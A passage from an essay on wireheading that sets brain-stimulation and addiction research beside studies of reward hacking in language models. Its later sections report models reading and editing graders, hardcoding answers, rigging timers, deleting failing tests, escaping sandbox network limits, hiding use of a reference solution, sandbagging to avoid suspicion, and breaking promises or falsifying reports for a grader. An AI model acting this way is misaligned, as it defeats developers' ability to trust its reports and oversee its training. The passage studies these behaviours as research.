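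In later experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats pressed a pedal at least 200 times in the first hour when it delivered a rewarding current to the brain, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most effective sites. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and raised the shock until they refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the brain current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food. In a 1956 article quoted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, a hungry rat always stopped for the current halfway down one arm of a maze and never went on to the food at the end.

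Access to the reward clearly changed what these rats did. They needed no idea of a reward signal, since credit assignment alone could strengthen the pressing. The result therefore supports the part of the argument about control more than the part about perception. It is weak evidence against the argument from values, because a rat presumably can't foresee what a habit of pressing will do to its other interests. In this respect it is like the newly built robot that Turner would keep away from the button.

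Rats press the lever until they are exhausted, as in the popular picture, only with electrodes at some sites. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or for 24. With constant access, its average rate fell from 1,000 presses an hour to about 42.

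Rats that could also set the strength of the current didn't push it to the maximum. In an experiment shown in Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two levers delivered the same pulses, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Over sessions of six and four hours, two rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a narrow range. They may have been choosing the level they liked best rather than showing moderation, because Olds found that in parts of the hypothalamus a stronger current also reaches cells whose stimulation is punishing.

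Olds's rats also help separate the effect of having tried the reward from the effect of having it available. When the experimenter switched off the current after half an hour, one rat pressed about seven times and went to sleep. A single free pulse was enough to start it pressing again. But a few days' experience also gave rats in a maze a lasting reason to seek the current, even before they had received any that day. Their average time to reach the pedal on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth.

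### Mice that had to pay for reward

Optogenetics lets researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activate them through an optical fibre. It is more selective than an electrode, which stimulates whatever cells lie near its tip, or a drug, which acts on many parts of the brain at once. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, let mice activate their own dopamine neurons this way and found that it was enough to produce compulsive self-stimulation without any drug. Since the activity of these neurons resembles a prediction error, this is about as close as an animal has come to setting its own training signal directly.

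Mice that press to stimulate their own dopamine neurons don't get full as they do with food. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found that their pressing didn't decline over time. But when the researchers changed how many presses each stimulation required, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match, as if they were aiming for a certain rate of stimulation rather than as much as possible.

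In the 2015 experiment, only some of the mice kept stimulating themselves despite punishment. In 2018 the same Geneva laboratory studied why, using 109 mice. After the mice had learned to press for stimulation, some of the stimulations came with an electric shock to the feet. About 60% of the mice persisted, and the rest largely gave up. A mouse that persisted in the first round of shocks usually persisted again in later rounds over two months. Before the shocks began, the two groups had stimulated themselves at similar rates and worked about equally hard when each stimulation required more and more presses, so neither measure predicted which mice would accept the shocks.

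Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the mice were genetically identical, so genes can't explain why some persisted and others gave up. The researchers suggested that the animals' individual experiences might have altered how their genes worked. They found that the mice that persisted had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to weigh up options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, those mice began to press compulsively. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

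Other experiments have found the same division. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third stimulation came with a shock, and some mice carried on while others quickly cut back. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) found in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* that only a fraction of mice kept taking cocaine despite the risk of a shock.

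Even the mice that gave up had pursued direct reward until it came with shocks. Their behaviour before the shocks therefore supports the view that access produces reward-driven behaviour. The results with shocks show that access alone doesn't determine how much an animal will endure for the reward, and that one learned connection in the brain can affect whether it gives up. Neither group of mice shows whether an animal would turn down a painless reward for something else it valued.

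### Patients who stimulated their own brains

People can foresee consequences, so patients with electrodes should be a better test of the argument from values. The earliest evidence, from the Tulane University psychiatrist Robert Heath, is poor. In one 1963 experiment, Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button that activated electrodes in eight of his brain structures. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated and how strong the stimulation was. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control.

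Heath's later work was ethically worse. In 1972 he implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, who had been repeatedly hospitalized for suicidal depression. Heath then tested whether pleasurable stimulation would lead the man to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes B-19 as consenting, but a suicidal patient is in a weak position to refuse a psychiatrist. The work also has scientific problems, because Heath studied a few seriously ill people, chose which brain areas they could stimulate, and relied on what they told the doctor treating them.

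Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. How often a person or a rat presses for stimulation therefore doesn't directly measure how good it feels.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain and given her a dial to adjust the current. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes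 of abnormal heart rhythm, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current than it was set to allow.

This patient's case is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument from values. She was an adult with a family and had not gone looking for pleasure, so neither immaturity nor self-selection explains what happened. She also had not simply stopped caring about the rest of her life. At times her values led her to plead for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, as the argument predicts, but each time she soon demanded it back.

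The case has limits as evidence. Her verbal abilities deteriorated during stimulation, so she may have been less able to think about consequences when deciding whether to continue. She also had severe pain, which the device was supposed to relieve. And doctors write up striking cases, not patients who ignore the dial. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off. Such reports show that direct access to reward can overwhelm a person's other concerns, but not how often it does.

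### What patients want from modern implants

Thousands of people now have implants for deep brain stimulation, which delivers steady pulses to a chosen region. Doctors normally set the strength, so most patients feel the effect without freely controlling it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. His neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, the man rated his happiness 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

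They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man later stopped coming to his check-ups. His request supports the view that people pursue direct reward once they have felt it and can get it. But he asked for less than the maximum because the top setting had made him anxious, and he accepted the refusal.

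Other patients with OCD have had similar experiences. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 7 of 18 patients described periods of unusually high spirits, lasting about two days, after a change in their stimulation settings. Most enjoyed these periods and wished they had been longer, though two found their energy a bit too much.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation*, Spiegel (2019) describes Megan, a woman with OCD who felt euphoric when doctors first turned her implant up to 3 volts. Within two days she couldn't sleep and her mind was racing, so they switched it off. After years of adjustments and broken wires, the implant began to work reliably in 2018, and she now has a job, a husband and a dog. About every six months, the benefits start to fade as she gets used to the current setting. She was at about 6 volts when Spiegel interviewed her,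 and the device can damage tissue above 10.5 volts, so she tries to make each setting last as long as possible.

Megan's caution fits the argument from values, since she has a life she wants to keep. It would also make sense for someone who wanted only reward and could plan ahead. If each increase were half a volt, the remaining 4.5 volts would allow nine more increases, which would last four and a half years at one every six months. Someone who wanted reward over the next 40 years would therefore ration them.

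Some patients prefer not to have the controls at all. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease and found that they wanted less control over their stimulators after surgery, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Among the 39 patients with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 53.8% before surgery to 76.9% six months after it, while the share who wanted to be in charge fell from 48.7% to 30.8%. Some patients gave both kinds of answer. The patients trusted the medical team, and many feared hurting themselves or breaking the device. Merner and colleagues also cite a small study of patients with depression or OCD, most of whom didn't want sole control either.

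The Parkinson's study is good evidence that people with a device in their brain don't automatically try to control it, but weak evidence that they would refuse direct reward. The stimulators were meant to improve movement, and the patients could only switch them on and off. They couldn't turn a dial and discover something they liked, as the woman with chronic pain did.

Doctors prescribe some Parkinson's patients drugs that replace or imitate dopamine to help them move more easily. The patients keep a supply at home, which gives them more freedom over how much they take. De la Casa-Fages and Grandas (2011), in *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, review cases in which patients come to take the drugs compulsively and seriously harm their social lives. These patients didn't start taking the drugs for pleasure, so their behaviour is harder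 to attribute to a taste for risk than the behaviour of someone who tries cocaine at a party. But Parkinson's damages the dopamine system, so they may be unusually vulnerable.

### How many drug users become dependent

Recreational drugs provide far more data. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* cites estimates by López-Quintero and colleagues that 67.5% of nicotine users, 22.7% of alcohol users and 8.9% of cannabis users eventually become dependent. The same 2011 analysis estimated 20.9% for cocaine users. An older American survey, described in *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use*, found lower rates, about 32% for tobacco and 15% for alcohol, partly because it counted people who had already become dependent instead of projecting the risk over a lifetime.

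Most people who try one of these drugs, other than nicotine, do not become dependent on it. This counts against the simplest version of the access explanation, in which brief experience of direct reward is enough to make anyone organise their life around it. It doesn't show that people who avoid dependence have refused direct reward. Someone who drinks with friends every weekend for 40 years without becoming dependent is still taking a drug partly for how it feels. This is closer to Byrnes's weak wireheading drive, a desire for reward that competes with other desires, than to a refusal on principle.

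These percentages are hard to interpret because they may overstate the risk of dependence in some ways and understate it in others. People choose whether to try a drug, and those who do may be more susceptible than those who don't. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 try cocaine and 20 become dependent. If the other 900 would have had a 5% risk, giving it to everyone would produce 65 dependent people, or 6.5% of the town, compared with 20% of those who chose to try it. However, law and stigma discourage people from continuing, so more would continue if the drug were cheap and respectable. Nicotine is legal, and a smoker can carry a day's supply in a pocket. That may help explain its high rate, which would support the view that constant access matters, but nicotine also differs chemically from the other drugs.

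Dependence also differs from pursuing reward, because withdrawal makes some people keep taking a drug to avoid feeling ill long after they have stopped enjoying it. Drugs have effects besides changing the reward signal. Alcohol calms people and impairs their judgement, and someone may drink mainly to feel less nervous at a party. Even smokers who think about cigarettes all day want cigarettes, much as Byrnes's agent wants the button pressed, and few of them care about the dopamine.

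### Sweetness and company as alternatives

In many of the animal experiments, the animals had little to do except press the lever. A rat alone in a bare cage is like a person with no friends, work or hobbies, so its behaviour may make direct reward look more attractive than it is. Researchers have tested this by offering animals an alternative to the lever.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Almost all of the rats preferred the saccharin, even at higher doses of cocaine and after a history of escalating cocaine use. Some rats strongly preferred cocaine at first and later switched. Rats also preferred sugar water to cocaine, so the result wasn't specific to a calorie-free sweetener. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured the strength of the preference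 by requiring up to 16 times as many lever presses for sweet water as for cocaine and finding the ratio at which each rat was indifferent.

However, the review *Sugar addiction* points out that in some other tests, rats seem less motivated to work for sugar than for cocaine or heroin. The reward a rat chooses when offered both may not be the one it works harder for when each is offered alone.

Company has a similar effect. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes experiments by Venniro and colleagues in which rats could press one lever for cocaine or another for time with another rat. They all chose company every time unless it came after a long delay or with a punishment. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* tested whether time with young rats could also suppress the search for cocaine or heroin after ten days of use. According to the review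 *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, isolation and social defeat generally increase later drug use, while rewarding company can protect even rats that have used drugs for a long time. But *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* reports that rats living in pairs take more cocaine if both can get it and less if only one can.

These rats had tried the drug and could have had more, so their choices are strong evidence against the idea that access alone is decisive. The choices don't clearly support Turner, even though the rats turned down a drug for something in the world. Sweetness and company produce reward signals too, and a learner that simply took the larger reward might make the same choices without caring about its companion in any other way. The effect of delay fits this explanation. Suppose company is worth 10 to a rat, cocaine is worth 6, and each step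 of waiting reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Company is worth 10 if it comes at once but only 5.9 after five steps, so the rat switches to immediate cocaine.

The closest human equivalent of moving a rat to a better cage is the return of American soldiers from Vietnam. Heroin was cheap and easy to find there in the early 1970s, and about a fifth of the enlisted men became addicted to narcotics. The sociologist Lee Robins traced a large sample of the men who served there after they came home. About half of those who had been addicted used heroin again, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years.

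The high rate of addiction in Vietnam supports the access explanation, since few of these men had been addicted before they went. Their behaviour afterwards fits Turner's view better. They knew what heroin felt like and could still find it in American cities, yet most used little or none. But heroin was also more expensive, weaker and riskier to buy at home, the men had left the fear and boredom of the war behind, and the army had tested their urine before letting them board the plane. Robins's figures can't separate the effect of families and jobs from the effect of losing an easy supply. They do imply that more than a third of the formerly addicted men used heroin again without becoming addicted again, so these men neither refused direct reward nor gave up everything else to get it.

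## What trained AI systems can see and change

Another part of the argument from hidden reward signals is that some AI systems have access to their reward that people lack. During ordinary training, a language model has no access to the reward number used to train it. But it often has a good deal of information about how its grader works, and sometimes has access to the files that will be used to score it.

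### One training step for a language model

Suppose developers ask a language model to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The model writes four separate answers. Another program, the grader, runs each answer on some test lists and gives it a 1 if every result is correct and a 0 otherwise. Answers 1 and 4 sort the numbers before picking the middle one, so they score 1. Answers 2 and 3 pick the middle number without sorting and score 0.

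A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The scores 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The group mean takes the place of the baseline b in the policy-gradient formula.

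The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers θ, so that every word of answers 1 and 4 becomes slightly more likely and every word of answers 2 and 3 slightly less likely. If all four answers begin with the same comment, the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel. Only the successful answers sort the list, so sorting becomes more common.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If all four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them. So even a model that was certain its answer was correct couldn't tell how strongly training would reinforce it.

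The formula also limits what a model could gain by forging its score. If answer 2 overwrites its own 0 with 1,000, its advantage rises to 1.73, the most any answer in a group of four can get, however large the forged number. The two correct answers are now far below the mean, so their advantages fall from +1 to −0.58. Training then weakens the honest solution it would otherwise strengthen.

### What stays out of the model's view

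When the model writes its fourth answer, its input consists of the problem and the words it has written so far. The training program calculates the scores and advantages afterwards and keeps them in its own memory. When the model gets this problem again, its weights have changed, but it has no record of the earlier attempt or its score. Unless someone puts these numbers into its input, the literal reward signal is as hidden from the model as a brain's is from a person.

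People at least have moods that partly follow recent prediction errors, and language models may have something loosely similar. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the AI company Anthropic's findings from testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model trying to prove an inequality that has no proof. A pattern of internal activity that Anthropic associates with desperation grew stronger with each failed attempt, then dropped sharply when the model settled for a trivial shortcut, even though the resulting proof was wrong. If this pattern works like a mood, it followed the model's own sense of progress rather than a grader's verdict. People in the neurofeedback experiments likewise felt better when they wrongly thought they were succeeding.

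### How models learn about their graders

A model that can't see its score may still be able to predict it. Much of the knowledge it needs comes from pretraining on text about how developers train models. Before any reinforcement learning, a model can already know that hidden tests usually decide the score of a programming answer. Infants and laboratory rats start with no comparable knowledge of their own reward systems.

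Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives several examples of the model reasoning about how its work would be graded. In one, a version from early in training was adding a post to a shop's social media scheduler. Nobody had told it that it was in training, but tasks like this contained hints, such as a nearly empty computer or unusually detailed instructions. The model listed what "the grader probably checks", including a discount code, a web address and the absence of hashtags. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be showing an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

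Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model when it reviewed these tasks. However, in a separate test with two conflicting requirements, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards favoured the one a grader could check more easily.

Models can also find out about their graders from files. A model that writes software usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that contains the project. If the developers leave tests or scoring rubrics there, the model can read them. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved partway through training. In some of their tests, the checkpoints searched for or opened the grader's files in up to a third of attempts. In one case, a hidden file in the sandbox checked for a particular piece of code, and the model added that code to its answer although the code was unrelated to the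 task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A user asked a checkpoint from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of text next to the request revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers selected transcripts like this one because they were striking, so the transcripts are evidence that a model can use such information but don't measure how often it does.

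The files a model can read sometimes include the answer to its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a programming task whose saved project history included a finished reference solution. The task didn't forbid looking at it. The model recognised that someone would grade the task, used the solution, and didn't mention this in its final report.

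Some tasks let a model submit an answer, see a score and try again. These tasks are the closest a language model comes to having the trash-collecting robot's lamp. In one such test, Mythos Preview reran unchanged code to try to get a better measurement, and wrote in its notes, "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". A model can also use its submissions to investigate the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

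For qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as clear writing, developers often use a second language model as a judge. They can show the judge's comments to the model being judged and let it revise its answer. Even if the model never sees the comments, it can learn through training which answers the judge rates highly. An automated monitor found that a version of Mythos 5 referred more often, as training went on, to guidelines that didn't appear in its task. Rewards could have taught the model these guidelines without anyone showing them to it, but it could also have been inventing them.

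### How often models think about being graded

Models rarely mention graders in their visible reasoning, so Anthropic also looked for references to graders in their internal activity. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short description. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic applied the tool at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had another model judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader.

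In about 5% of the episodes, the tool detected thoughts about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own words mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, Opus 4.8 appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader.

These figures are rough, as Anthropic acknowledges. The tool sometimes invents descriptions, which would make the figures too high. But it can also miss a great deal because it samples so few points. Suppose an episode is 5,000 words long and the model thinks about its grader during 20 of them. The chance that 50 random points include at least one of those words is

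1 − (1 − 20/5,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

so the method would miss about four out of five such episodes.

Anthropic compared programming environments where Mythos 5 was likely to exploit a judge with environments where this was less likely. Thoughts about exploiting the grader occurred almost entirely in the first group. In that group, both these thoughts and simple awareness of being graded became more common during training.

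Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, point out its own good conduct or state that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward. The researchers didn't measure other effects, but they had the impression that the programs themselves changed little. So at least some of this activity was affecting the model's behavior, mainly how it presented its work. Anthropic did this analysis on a different version of the model from the one it released.

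### Ways to influence the score

The formula reward = R(O(S)) helps classify the ways models have raised their scores. For a programming task, S is the actual state of the program, O is the information about it from the tests, the clock and the model's report, and R is the rule that turns this information into a score.

Many well-known cases of cheating leave both O and R alone. If a model writes the expected test answers into its program, the tests still run as designed and the scoring rule stays the same, but the program doesn't work on anything else. This is reward hacking, but not tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit cases of it in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On programming problems that had no legitimate solution, Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of attempts, or 20% when its instructions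 discouraged cheating. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated in 45% of attempts, or 37.5% with those instructions.

A model can also try to persuade its grader. If Mythos 5 tells a judge how carefully it has followed the instructions, the judge may view the same program more favorably, which mildly influences O. If it convinced the judge that the instructions were unreasonable and an easier standard should apply, it would change R.

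More serious interference with O gives the grader false information. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5 trying to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Højmark and colleagues recount how Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score from the automatic grader would have no reason to do this. The behaviour makes more sense if the model expected a person to look at the result.

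AI systems can also manipulate the clocks that time their code. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to speed up a program that trains language models, it found that one function ran outside the timed part of the code and moved all the work there, so the clock timed only a simple lookup. METR described a similar case in its June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but it instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off a feature that the scoring program needed for accurate timing.

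METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of tasks and in under 1% of attempts at another. In the first set, the model could read the whole scoring program. METR suggested this explained the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

A model can change R itself only by altering the grader. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview did this in two of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities, where it changed the scoring system to always return a perfect score. During training, the model sometimes deleted tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. If the grader relied on those tests, deleting them would also change R.

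No model in these incidents overwrote the reward that its own training program had stored. Developers can keep that number on a separate computer that the model can't access from its sandbox. In the Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Claude occasionally altered its reward function, but it could do so only because the researchers had deliberately given it access.

Sandboxes aren't perfectly secure. During its training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the network access to download data that would help with its task, and Anthropic found no sign of goals unrelated to its tasks. But a model that can leave its sandbox might also be able to reach the stored reward.

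### Training, testing and everyday use

Most of the tampering described above happened during tests. When METR or Anthropic tests a finished model, its weights don't change, so a score the model gives itself can't strengthen the behaviour that produced it. The score therefore isn't a reward signal in the strict sense. These incidents are good evidence that models can interfere with a grader when they can access its files, but weaker evidence that models have ever controlled the signal that trains them.

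A trained AI system may receive no score during everyday use. People's brains keep learning from reward throughout their lives, but a released model's weights are usually frozen. Pressing a reward button can't change the goals of a model with frozen weights, which removes one of Turner's reasons for expecting an agent to leave the button alone. A press also can't start a habit, so an accidental one is less dangerous than it would be during training.

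A model's current behaviour can still eventually earn a reward if developers collect conversations and users' ratings and train a later version on them. A model can also adapt without a change to its weights if it sees its past scores, as Branwen's network with two levers does.

Mythos 5 responds to some of the differences between training and everyday use. Anthropic found few thoughts about graders in the model's programming sessions with Anthropic employees. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like those sessions, the model advertised its conduct less and earned less reward, but its awareness of being graded fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must have encouraged these habits too.

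The table compares two people with two models that are still in training. One model's grader runs on a separate computer, and the other's is a program in the sandbox that the model can edit. The patient who turned the dial on her brain implant felt the result at once. A model that edits its grader may not perceive any reward while it works. It becomes more likely to edit the grader again only when its weights are later changed.

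| Kind of access | Person | Person with an electrode | Model with a hidden grader | Model with an editable grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the signal while acting | Partly, through moods and pleasures | Partly, through strong sensations | Only if someone shows it the score | Only if it sees the score or can run the grader itself |
| Knowing how it is computed | A little, from incomplete science | A little, plus what the switch does | Often a lot, from pretraining and hints in the task | Can read the program |
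| Inferring it from consequences | Yes, from changes in habits and tastes | Yes | Partly, from habits that training has left | Partly, and by experimenting with the grader |
| Giving the reward function false inputs | Weakly, by imagining rewards | Weakly, by imagining rewards | Yes, by misleading a judge or misreporting its work | Yes, and by interfering with tests or clocks |
| Changing the reward function | Slowly, through new needs and goals | Slowly, through new needs and goals | Only by persuading a judge | Yes, at once |
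| Setting the signal directly | No | Largely, within the limits of the device | No, unless it escapes its sandbox | Only if the stored reward is also within reach |

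## Whether knowledge of the grader changes what models do

A model that can open its scoring program can often edit it too, so knowledge of the grader and control over it often occur together. To find out which one affects the model's behavior, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

The best-known early experiment, which Turner cites, varied both knowledge of the reward function and control over it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to its reward function. In rare cases Claude changed the function, which showed that a habit of gaming tasks can spread to the reward itself. But Claude could both read and change the code, so the experiment doesn't show how knowledge alone would have affected its behaviour.

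### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues vary only what a model believes about the grader, by teaching two copies of the model opposite claims about what the grader rewards. Neither copy gains any control over a grader, and the test doesn't train either one. If the copies behave differently, the likely cause is their beliefs about the grader.

To teach each set of facts, the researchers have a language model write about 4,600 fake articles, memos, transcripts and forum threads that treat the facts as true, for example that OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to programs with double quotation marks. They then continue training the copy on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining material. The documents never show an AI system acting on what the grader rewards, because the copy might simply imitate that behavior.

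Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would take much less work, but models don't readily accept such statements as true. In one hand-picked transcript, a model faced with a conflict between a grader and its users sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward this. Anyone who read only its answer would have concluded that it didn't care about graders.

Teaching one belief at a time didn't work either, because the resulting behavior could have several explanations. If a copy learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them or, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the documents may just have primed it to use them. The researchers saw a similar problem in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading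 that European law required list comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and started using them.

Their solution is to set the grader against somebody else. One copy learns that the grader wants feature f and that another party, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the other party wants f)

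A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

In the Broken Promises Coding test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to complete its programming task. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other has learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task done. Højmark and colleagues ran this test about 300 times per condition on an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3.

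| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column is there because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. The log-odds gap is

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. At the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are about 6.7 to 1 under one belief and 0.1 to 1 under the other, so the belief changes the odds by a factor of about 68. At the early checkpoint the factor is about 2.

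The gap measures the grader's influence relative to the leadership's. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of an action by g in the direction the grader favors, and the leadership's preference likewise shifts them by d. The first copy's log-odds are then the usual level plus (g − d), the second copy's are the usual level minus (g − d), and the gap is 2(g − d). A gap of zero could mean that neither preference affects the model or that both affect it equally. The gap could also grow during training because the grader's influence increased or because the leadership's decreased.

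Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. The simplest explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, a sensible assumption after a long series of programming tests. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because both contain so much about honesty.

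A second test, Log Falsification, showed the same pattern. The model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The grader's supposed preference had a small effect on the early checkpoint's behavior and a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

These results count against the view that a policy ignores a reward it can't observe. Neither copy saw a score, yet the late copy's beliefs about its grader largely determined whether it lied. The results don't rule out Ngo's view that capable policies would pursue reward as a means to other goals, because the test doesn't show whether a model pursues reward as a means or for its own sake. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalls that people who saw o3's reasoning from the end of this training often called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and worried less as a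 result. But a model that wanted a high score in this episode would break the same promises as a model that wanted to avoid retraining.

The result is also consistent with Turner's prediction, though less clearly. Turner's 70% limit applies to choosing reward over a completed task, so the 87% figure doesn't breach it. The grader in this test rewarded completing the task, so the model gave up its promise rather than the task. The model also had no access to the reward signal.

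The two checkpoints had been trained for capabilities but not for safety. The figures show what capabilities training produced in one run of one model, and they don't estimate how often OpenAI's released o3 would break a promise.

### Quotation marks and loops

Reading thousands of documents about honesty may change how a model treats honesty for many reasons. Most of the measurements therefore concern style, such as whether a program uses list comprehensions or loops, uses single or double quotation marks, and handles errors gracefully or stops at once. These choices have no correct answer, so there is little reason for a model to favor one option except that somebody likes it.

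Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They included the law because they expected it to have the least influence on a model writing code. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. They then looked at the style of the copies' code in 14 tests.

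In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. In pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed much less. This is the best evidence that training changed something specific to graders. If late checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents or at obeying whoever the documents described, the other gaps should have grown too.

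The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, where the researchers scored the style of the code separately from the lie. It was smaller, and sometimes absent, on longer programming exercises and on tasks that contained a moral dilemma. The copies may seek reward less in those settings, or they may fail to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that copies often stated a belief correctly when asked but didn't recall it while working.

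The early and late checkpoints behaved similarly in simpler tests, which put hints about grading in the prompt. The early checkpoint reasoned openly about the grader in 30% of these transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39%, compared with 32% and 42% for the late one. Since the actions were more common than the open reasoning, reading a model's reasoning would miss some of its reward-seeking.

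### Models with known aims

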